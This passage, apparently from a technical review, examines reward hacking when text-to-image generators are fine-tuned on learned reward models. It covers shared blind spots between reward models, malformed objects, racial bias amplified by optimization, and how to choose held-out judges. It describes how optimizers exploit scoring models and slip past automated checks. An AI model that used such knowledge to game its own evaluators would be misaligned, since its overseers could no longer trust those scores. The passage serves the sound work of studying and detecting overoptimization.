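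ImageReward did not always rank these generators as people did. On user prompts it scored the HPS-tuned generator slightly above the PickScore-tuned one, 0.475 to 0.462, but people preferred the PickScore-tuned generator more often. On MT Bench it scored the PickScore-tuned generator above the one tuned on ImageReward itself, again contrary to the human ratings.

With these margins of error, neither reversal proves that ImageReward was wrong. But a difference of 0.013 on ImageReward corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.3% to 49.7%, which is not a good reason to choose one generator over the other.

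Human preference for the tuned generator fell sharply over three rounds of RAFT, another method in the same paper. RAFT generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the generator on the 10,000 images that ImageReward ranks best, and repeats the process with the new generator. On user prompts, the tuned generator beat the original in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

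Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and to the limited quality of the generated training images. Repeatedly training a generator on its own images can damage it whatever the reward, so ImageReward's errors may account for only part of the decline. The comparison also lacks held-out scores for the three rounds, so it does not show whether PickScore or HPS scores fell too.

### Weakening the penalty

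In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) tuned a consistency model, a type of generator that needs only a few steps per image. Their method sends the reward's gradient back through all eight steps and penalizes the generator for moving away from the original model. They trained on 4,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and tested on 500 others. The table shows some results with and without a KL penalty.

| Target reward | Penalty | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP |
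|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 21.18 | 0.261 | 0.023 | 0.254 |
| HPS v2 | None | 21.29 | Target | 0.298 | 0.247 |
| HPS v2 | KL | 21.69 | Target | 0.651 | 0.263 |
| PickScore | None | Target | 0.273 | 0.163 | 0.254 |
| PickScore | KL | Target | 0.279 | 0.485 | 0.268 |
| Aesthetic score | None | 21.24 | 0.264 | 0.186 | 0.260 |
| Aesthetic score | KL | 21.63 | 0.286 | 0.521 | 0.266 |

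Every held-out preference score in the table was higher with the penalty than without it, but even the scores without it were above the original generator's. A team that tuned without a penalty and compared the result only with the original would have reported an improvement.

Shekhar and Zhang also measured human preference at different penalty strengths after 10,000 training iterations. With a strong penalty, people's preferences nearly matched the reward model's predictions. As the penalty weakened, the predictions rose faster than human preference, which peaked at a penalty weight of 0.0001 and then fell while the predictions kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for text, using an artificial judge, as this study found with people judging images.

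The generators with a KL penalty in the table used the penalty weight at which human preference peaked. This weight did better than no penalty on both the held-out scores and the human preference curve. The curve was not plotted alongside a held-out reward, so it cannot show whether one would have peaked at the same weight. Shekhar and Zhang do not report how many human judgements each point on the curve is based on.

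Their main user study had ten participants and used 300 prompts. For each target reward, it compared their best generator with one tuned on the same reward by RLCM, a reinforcement-learning method for consistency models. Participants clearly preferred the new method's images overall and for visual appeal, but only modestly preferred them for matching the prompt. With the aesthetic predictor as the target, the two methods matched the prompt about equally well.

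Most of the held-out scores were better for the method that participants preferred. With HPS v2 as the target, for example, the ImageReward score was 0.651 for the new method with a KL penalty and 0.505 for RLCM. Both generators in each comparison were tuned, though, so the study does not show how much either improved on the original model.

### Counting to six

In an earlier study, *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization by tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four rewards. Two were based on CLIP (CLIP itself and PickScore) and two on BLIP models (BLIP-2 and ImageReward). Excessive optimization made the images match the prompt less well and reduced their fidelity. Kim and colleagues' evidence for this is sample images, but they also collected human labels that help explain it.

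Three annotators judged whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. Some of the prompts asked for one to six objects of a single kind, such as "three deer". For each prompt, Kim and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a reward model scores a correct image above an incorrect one. The table averages their results over 25 kinds of object. TextNorm is the remedy they propose.

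| Scorer | Prompts for two objects | Prompts for six objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| TextNorm | 0.86 | 0.76 |

ImageReward and PickScore usually recognized two objects, but with six, ImageReward did no better than chance and PickScore did only a little better. PickScore's lead over CLIP was as large with three objects (0.81 against 0.62) as with two, but there was almost no lead with five or six. If a generator tuned on PickScore drew five deer instead of six, a check with ImageReward would probably miss the error, even though ImageReward has a different encoder and labels.

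TextNorm is built from the same two reward models. It scores the image y against the original prompt x₀ and against similar prompts x₁ to x_m with a different meaning, such as "five deer", and then computes

$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

where r is the original reward and τ sets how sharply the formula responds to differences. Suppose a handsome picture of five deer scores 1.5 for "six deer" and 1.6 for "five deer", while a plainer picture of six deer scores 0.9 and 0.4. The original reward favours the first picture. With τ = 1 and only these two prompts, the new score is 0.48 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so the correct picture wins.

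The improvement at six objects suggests that the two reward models contain some information about the number of objects, but that an image's general appeal outweighs it. Appeal raises the image's score for every prompt, so it largely cancels in the formula. Su and colleagues' training pairs, each with one image and two captions, work for the same reason. The 0.76 may be slightly too high, since Kim and colleagues tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark.

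Three annotators also compared generators tuned on TextNorm with the original generator and with generators tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. After supervised fine-tuning on selected images, they judged the TextNorm generator better at matching the prompt about twice as often as worse, and image quality was similar. Reinforcement learning improved the match more but made the images look worse.

Kim and colleagues suspect that this happened because the benchmark's annotators had mainly judged how well images matched the prompt. Tuning TextNorm to agree with those labels would have produced a reward that neglected appearance, and the stronger optimizer exploited this. Human labels can also miss part of what matters if the annotators' instructions leave it out.

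The comparison used 60 sets of four images, apparently for the same 30 prompts on which the generators had been tuned. That is enough sets to detect a two-to-one advantage, but the results are weak evidence of how the generators would perform on new prompts.

### Malformed objects

The blind spot for structural flaws reported in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* extends to rewards that have little in common. The team tuned Janus-Pro, a generator that produces images as sequences of tokens, for about 3,000 steps with each of four targets:

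- HPS v2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together.

Each reward had its own side effects. HPS v2 led to vivid, over-saturated images, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four rewards also led to malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

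Most of the other scores did not show a general improvement. Training on HPS v2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered scores for matching the prompt, and training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore did not rise consistently with any training target, even the closely related HPS v2. The HPS v2 run was also very strongly optimized, since its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

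To test the rewards directly, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had labelled as malformed. A tie counts as half a correct answer in the accuracy column.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
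| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The margin of error is about seven points for the scorers with few ties. HPS v2 was therefore no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor may favour malformed images. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, because they still count a racket with a bent frame as a racket.

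ImageReward did noticeably better, so the blind spot is not universal. If a generator is tuned on HPS v2, ImageReward has some chance of detecting malformed objects that the aesthetic predictor would miss. But its accuracy is 68%, so a modest bonus for colour could easily outweigh its penalty for a malformed hand.

It is less clear that optimization made these defects more common. The team scored the generators on EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a multimodal model rates whether images are faithful to reality. For the smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, faithfulness was 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four targets. Training on the rewards seems to have had little effect on the malformed objects. This fits the case in the statistical model where both rewards omit part of quality, which is less serious than both rewarding the defect.

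The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the relative probability of the answer "no". The team started with a simple question and had a language model rewrite it based on the wrong answers it produced on about 200 labelled samples. The final prompt mentions specific problems, such as blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If those samples overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is an overestimate.

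Adding ArtifactReward to the target changed the results substantially. The table, from the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, gives scores for the larger, seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated realism and aesthetics.

| Target reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.869 |
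| HPS v2 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.854 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 1.068 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.896 |
| HPS v2, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.984 |

Training on HPS v2 alone made the images more attractive but less realistic. An evaluation that used only the aesthetic rating would have missed the drop in realism, and the aesthetic predictor might miss it too. The smaller generator's realism instead rose under HPS v2, from 0.355 to 0.452. Its images were much less realistic to begin with, so it may have had more room to improve under almost any preference reward.

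ArtifactReward raised realism and faithfulness ratings in both rows but lowered aesthetics somewhat. AI models made all these ratings, and the team did not ask people to compare the final generators. People did label the pairs that exposed the blind spot, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence that ArtifactReward fixes it.

### Changes in apparent race

Unlike the malformed objects, the next error is actively encouraged by two rewards. In April 2026, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether reward models change the people in an image when the prompt does not mention race. They used prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" with three generators that make an image in one step. They kept the generators' weights fixed and changed only the starting noise, over 100 gradient steps.

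The team first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimized the noise for each reward and classified the person again. As a control, they optimized the noise for a measure of fine detail that uses no training data. The table shows how often the classification changed to White or stayed White.

| Target reward | Black to White | Asian to White | White, unchanged |
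|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 63.6% |
| Control | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% |
| Number of starting images | 461 | 147 | 1,114 |

HPS v2 uses CLIP and ImageReward uses BLIP, yet optimising for either one turned most images of Black people into images that the classifier labelled White. PickScore starts from the same encoder as HPS v2, but optimising for it caused this change slightly less often than the control did. A team that optimised for HPS v2 and held out ImageReward because its encoder was different would therefore have chosen a reward with the same error.

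The cause could be something that HPS v2 and ImageReward share and PickScore lacks, such as DiffusionDB prompts or paid annotators, but the experiment does not test this. Some of the bias may also predate preference training, since plain CLIP produced the same change in about a third of the images.

A separate test by Abdel Magid and colleagues supports the finding. They had the reward models score sets of images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person. HPS v2 and ImageReward tended to score White people highest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". PickScore showed a smaller tendency in the same direction, so it might not strongly penalise a generator that another reward had pushed that way.

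There are enough images to rule out sampling error as the explanation for the main result, although the prompts cover only 15 occupations. The classification is a bigger concern. The team used a CLIP model to compare each image with photographs of people who had reported their own race, and no human raters checked the labels. Changes in lighting or style could have affected some labels. But the control used the same classifier and changed only 10% of the images of Black people, so classifier noise is unlikely to explain a figure above 80%.

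Each reward had its own weight, so the optimization may also have been stronger for some rewards than for others. Weaker optimization cannot fully explain PickScore's low figure, because optimizing for PickScore changed the images considerably in another way. In a test with full-body pictures, it increased the share that a classifier flagged as sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any reward.

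An ordinary preference study could miss the change in race as well. A rater choosing the better of two good pictures of a doctor has no reason to object that the person in one of them is White. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing many images, or by comparing each image with its original and checking what changed besides quality.

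## Judges that share less with the target reward

By 2026, researchers could check a tuned generator with several newer kinds of judge. Each kind overlaps less with the reward models of 2023, but none is fully independent of them.

| Judge | What it stops sharing with the older rewards | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 and similar models | CLIP or BLIP encoder | Preference labels, prompts |
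| General models prompted as judges | Encoder and, as far as anyone knows, labels | Web data; most training data is undisclosed |
| DiNa-LRM, on diffusion features | CLIP or BLIP image encoder | HPSv3's labels; the generator's own features |
| Object and text checkers | Preference labels | Sometimes a CLIP component |
| Arena reward | Encoder and labels | The habits of people voting quickly online |

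### Reward models built on vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Developers turn one into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a score. HPSv3's network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, so the model can treat a doubtful pair as uncertain. With the same Qwen2-VL encoder and data, this change raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%.

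HPSv3 has a new encoder, but almost half of its labels come from the older datasets. The best evidence that it helps comes from Ma and colleagues, who used several rewards in turn to pick a generator for each prompt and then refine its best image. In an evaluation of 100 text–image pairs, people preferred the images chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. HPSv3 is therefore better than ImageReward for selecting images, but the study did not test whether its errors differ from those of the older models.

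Optimization can exploit HPSv3. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on HPSv3 for 1,000 steps. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while a checklist score for following the prompt fell by about 14%. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's on only 32.9% of prompts.

A vision-language model can also contain a CLIP encoder. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, built one version of LLaVA-Reward on Phi-3.5-vision and froze its visual encoder, a CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained separate add-on weights for each aspect of quality. On MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs, this version was 66.2% accurate at judging how well images matched the prompt, against 64.6% for PickScore and 70.1% for HPS v2.1. On safety it was 92.1% accurate, against about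 42% for the two older rewards. LLaVA-Reward was trained on safety labels, which the older datasets hardly covered, so the new labels probably mattered more than the new architecture.

### General models prompted as judges

A team can also show two images to a general model such as GPT-4o and ask which is better. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) compared such judges with more than 40 AI researchers, who rated pairs of images from 14 open generators overall and on six attributes. The table shows how well each judge's overall ratings correlated with the researchers'.

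| Judge | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Reward model | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.461 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 0.407 |
| HPS v2 | Reward model | 0.398 |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 0.398 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Prompted | 0.362 |
| VQAScore | Question-answering model | 0.356 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted | 0.286 |
| Pixtral | Prompted | 0.140 |

The raters judged at least 30 images each, which suggests 1,200 or more pairs. With that many pairs, the gap between PickScore and GPT-4o could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the general model was better. Only one person rated each pair, which adds noise and lowers every correlation. The prompted models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

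A judge with the same accuracy as PickScore is still useful if it makes different errors, and the attribute ratings suggest that prompted models do. Claude's overall ratings depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present, while people's depended little on this. The prompted models were poor at judging anatomy, even in a test that people find easy, which used simple 3D bodies, half of them with impossible joint positions. A prompted judge might therefore notice a missing object that a preference reward ignores, but might also accept a malformed arm.

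### A reward built on the generator's own features

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, made a reward model called DiNa-LRM from a diffusion model, SD3.5-M. It adds noise to the latent of an image, passes the result through SD3.5-M once, and computes a score from the features in several layers. During training, both images in a preference pair receive the same noise. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

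$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, t is the noise level from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 0.2 means a 92% preference on clean images but only 60% at t = 0.4. The formula thus keeps training from demanding confident answers about images that the noise has partly hidden.

DiNa-LRM was trained on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, HPSv3's main training dataset. On HPDv3's test set it scored 75.0%, close to HPSv3's 76.0% and well above PickScore's 65.7%. On ImageReward's test set it scored 60.3%, below both PickScore and HPS v2. Much of its accuracy may therefore be specific to HPDv3.

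Liu and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on DiNa-LRM for 150 steps and held out PickScore, which has a different encoder and was not trained on HPDv3. Both scores rose together. In longer runs, however, the generator began to add unrequested objects and drift in style.

DiNa-LRM is a questionable judge of SD3.5-M because its features come from SD3.5-M itself and may miss the same details. It also scores the latent rather than the finished pixels, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may underweight pixel-level artifacts. It would be more independent when judging an unrelated generator.

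### Checkers for objects and rendered text

GenEval relies on an object detector. Text checkers use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words in an image and compare them with the prompt. Neither is trained on preference labels, though GenEval uses a CLIP model to identify colours.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used these checks as targets and preference rewards as held-out measures. Its baseline, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. GRPO normally divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns trivial differences into large updates when the images score nearly the same. Some runs omit this division. β is the weight of the KL penalty.

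| Training of SD3.5-M | Target score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text rendering, 600 steps** | | | | | |
| Original generator | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 0.61 |
| GRPO, β = 0, no division | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 4.88 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 0.90 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 5.07 | 0.92 |
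| **GenEval, 2,000 steps** | | | | | |
| Original generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 |
| GRPO, β = 0, no division | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 0.79 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 |

Without a penalty, both targets rose sharply while all four preference rewards fell. The images had noise, artifacts and blurred backgrounds.

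When the target reward is a text checker or an object detector, preference rewards are better held-out measures than when the target is another preference reward, because the target makes a different kind of error. A text checker gives a full score to correct text on an ugly background, and a detector accepts a recognizable dog surrounded by noise. Neither check rewards saturated colour or smooth, simple surfaces, as preference rewards often do. In the statistical model, the shared error S is close to zero, so there is no particular reason to expect a generator that exploits the check to score well on PickScore.

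The four held-out rewards overlap with one another and differ in sensitivity. For GRPO without a penalty on GenEval, the fall in HPSv3 corresponds to a predicted preference of up to 95% for the original images, while the falls in PickScore and ImageReward correspond to only 62% and 52%. The earlier test with six objects showed that none of these rewards is a reliable check on the object count.

GARDO applies its KL penalty only to the images with the highest suspicion scores, about 10% of each batch. An image's suspicion score is the share of the batch it beats on the target reward, minus the average share it beats on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% and 30% on the other two, gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO also updates the reference generator during training and gives extra credit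 to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

On GenEval, GARDO and unpenalized GRPO reached the same target score, so GARDO's 2.5-point advantage on HPSv3 does not come from optimizing less. Its aesthetic and ImageReward scores are not fully held out, because GARDO used both in deciding which images to penalize. Those two scores ended above the original generator's, while PickScore and HPSv3, the cleaner measures, ended slightly below. These results support the claim that GARDO does less damage than unpenalized GRPO at the same target score, but not that it improves image quality in general.

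In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) found a similar split without such a filter. They tuned SD3.5-M on CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore, then added either a text-rendering or a GenEval reward. The table shows results from four held-out judges for their baseline, which gives each reward a fixed weight.

| Held-out judge | With text rendering | With GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.14 → 1.42 | 1.02 → 1.20 |
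| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 → 5.49 | 5.95 → 5.86 |
| HPSv3 | 12.69 → 12.74 | 9.19 → 8.02 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.02 → 3.15 | 2.68 → 2.67 |

When GenEval was included, a paper that held out only ImageReward would have reported an improvement, while one that held out only HPSv3 would have reported a decline. The HPSv3 decline is harder to dismiss because HPSv3 shares labels with two of the targets and still fell. But its final score varied by about 0.95 between training runs, and three runs are too few to confirm the decline.

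### The Arena reward and the spread of Qwen

Arena is a website where people compare images from different generators without knowing which generator made each one. Ban and colleagues trained the Arena reward on about 5 million of the site's votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The reward shares no known labels with the older rewards and extrapolates less when it scores current generators. The team also slightly varied the colours of the training images and added noise to them, so that the reward would depend less on such details.

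It did not reliably improve FLUX.2-dev when used as the only target. The team then combined a preference reward with checklists of what each prompt asked for. They also added detectors for garbled text and for a drift toward photographs when the user wanted another style, two exploits they had found by inspecting failures. The tuned generator scored 1202 on Arena's public leaderboard, against 1133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that difference predicts that people prefer the tuned generator about 60% of the time, plus or minus two to three percentage points.

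With Gemini as judge, the figure was 66.0% for the version trained with the Arena reward and 62.6% for the one trained with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it was 57.2% and 62.3%, respectively. Gemini's figures may be slightly too high. It was also not an independent judge, because Gemini models had filtered the training prompts, written the checklists and selected the best of five checkpoints. Luck in selecting the checkpoint could add at most about 1.5 points. The comparison with the leaderboard is rough because the leaderboard used different prompts and opponents.

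New votes from the same website can confirm that Arena's users like the images. But if those users share a habit, such as choosing the more dramatic picture at a glance, it would raise both the reward and the leaderboard score, so the new votes would not reveal it.

The Arena reward also starts from a Qwen model, as do many other recent judges:

| Model or judge | Starting model |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters |
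| LLaVA-Reward, larger version | A Qwen vision-language model |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL |
| *Arena-T2I Hard* checklist judge | Qwen3.5, 27 billion |
| Arena reward | Qwen3.6, 27 billion |
| Ban and colleagues' checklist judge and exploit detectors | Qwen3.6, 27 billion |

Replacing one shared encoder with another can recreate the same problem. The Arena reward, the checklist judge and the exploit detectors all use Qwen models, so they may all miss whatever Qwen's visual features leave out. The generator can overlap with them too, since Ideogram 4, which Ban and colleagues also tuned, encodes prompts with Qwen3-VL. These models are from different generations of Qwen and had different further training, so their errors need not match, and nobody appears to have measured how often they do.

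### Choosing and reporting a panel

*Arena-T2I Hard* criticizes the common practice of reporting progress on "the same reward family used for training". A paper can avoid this by stating the encoder, preference data and prompt sources of every judge. It should also report whether a judge helped to filter prompts, write checklists, penalize images or select checkpoints, because each role lets the judge influence the result.

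At least one judge should have both a different encoder and different labels from the target. For the common targets, the choices are:

| Target reward | Judges with a known overlap | Better-separated judges |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | HPS v2 (encoder), HPSv3 (labels) | ImageReward |
| HPS v2 | PickScore (encoder), HPSv3 (labels) | ImageReward |
| ImageReward | HPSv3 (labels) | PickScore or HPS v2 |
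| HPSv3 | PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, DiNa-LRM (labels); Qwen judges (encoder family) | A prompted GPT or Gemini model |
| Arena reward | Qwen judges (encoder family) | PickScore, HPS v2 or ImageReward |
| Object or text check | Other checkers of the same kind | Any preference reward |

Judges that meet both conditions can still make the same errors. HPS v2 and ImageReward meet both, yet they share the racial bias described earlier. A panel for a preference reward should therefore also include a checker or checklist, and someone should compare tuned images with their originals.

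Checklists need careful scoring because some questions depend on others. *Arena-T2I Hard* splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions and records these dependencies, so that if an image has no dog, "Is the dog brown?" also counts as failed. The Qwen judge agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions about 100 images. A generator trained with the checklist as its reward, but without the dependencies, won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained on the full checklist.

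Reporting the whole optimization curve matters because results at the final checkpoint depend on when the team stopped training. DiNa-LRM looked safe at 150 steps but less safe later. Plots of held-out score against target reward, like those for TDPO, are the clearest, especially if they show several training runs and the original generator. A team that selects its checkpoint with one judge should report the result with another.

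The last step is to calibrate the panel against people. *Arena-T2I Hard* is a rare example, with 1,899 human votes comparing its best generator with six others. People and Gemini agreed on the winner in all six comparisons. A stricter test is to use the votes and the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how often people would prefer each tuned generator to the original SD3.5-M, then compare those estimates with Gemini's direct verdicts.

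| Target reward | Preferred to the original by Gemini | Preferred by people, inferred |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.2% | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 43% |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 6% |
| Average of four rewards | 38.2% | 35% |

The inferred figures have margins of error of up to about eight points, so three of the four rows broadly agree. Gemini greatly understated the damage for ImageReward, which shows that a judge can identify the winner every time and still be far off on the size of the difference.

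A small human sample can correct this kind of error. Suppose a judge prefers the tuned generator on 62% of 5,000 prompts. On a random 300 of them, the judge prefers it 63% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. The corrected estimate is 62 + (57 − 63) = 56%. When preferences are close to even, this simple correction is more precise than the 300 human votes alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about three-quarters of the pairs. At 86% agreement, it is about as precise as 1.8 times as many human votes. The sample must come from the tuned generator's outputs, because a correction measured on ordinary images may not hold for optimized ones.

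### Averaging several rewards into one target

Some teams optimize an average of several rewards, hoping that their errors will cancel. Suppose each of m rewards equals Q + S + Eᵢ, with every term independent and of variance 1. Selecting on their average raises quality and the shared error by the same amount:

$$\Delta Q = \Delta S = \frac{k}{\sqrt{2 + 1/m}}$$

In best-of-16 selection, using four rewards instead of one raises the gain in quality from 1.02 to 1.18. The private errors shrink, but the shared error also grows from 1.02 to 1.18 because less noise interferes with selection. Even with unlimited rewards, the gain in quality would reach only 1.25. A held-out reward with the same shared error would still overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

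The fourth row of the table above is such an average, combining PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0. *Arena-T2I Hard* attributes its poor result to an aesthetic bias that all four share. That is plausible, but two of the four were harmful alone, and the reward with the largest spread can dominate a weighted sum. On Gemini's verdicts, the average beat HPSv3 and ImageReward but lost to PickScore, as one would also expect from mixing good and bad rewards. On FLUX.1-dev, it neither helped nor harmed, with a win rate of 51.0%.

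Combining different kinds of reward worked better. The best generator in *Arena-T2I Hard* used only PickScore and the checklist, each rescaled within its group of images so that neither dominated. People preferred it to the four-reward version 70.2% of the time. In language models, too, ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs.

How a reward is combined with the rest of the target also matters. Ban and colleagues first added their exploit detectors to the target as one more score, and Gemini preferred the resulting generator to the original on 52.6% of prompts. They then used the detectors only as a veto, which cancels a positive preference reward when it finds an exploit. The generator could no longer earn reward just by satisfying the detectors, and the win rate rose to 63.5%.

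A reward used in the target, whether in an average, a filter or a veto, can no longer serve as a held-out judge. A team that averages PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward and HPSv3 has used most of the public preference rewards, and each remaining one probably shares labels or an encoder with one of those four. It is safer to choose the held-out judges before training begins and to keep at least one reward that shares little with the target out of every stage.
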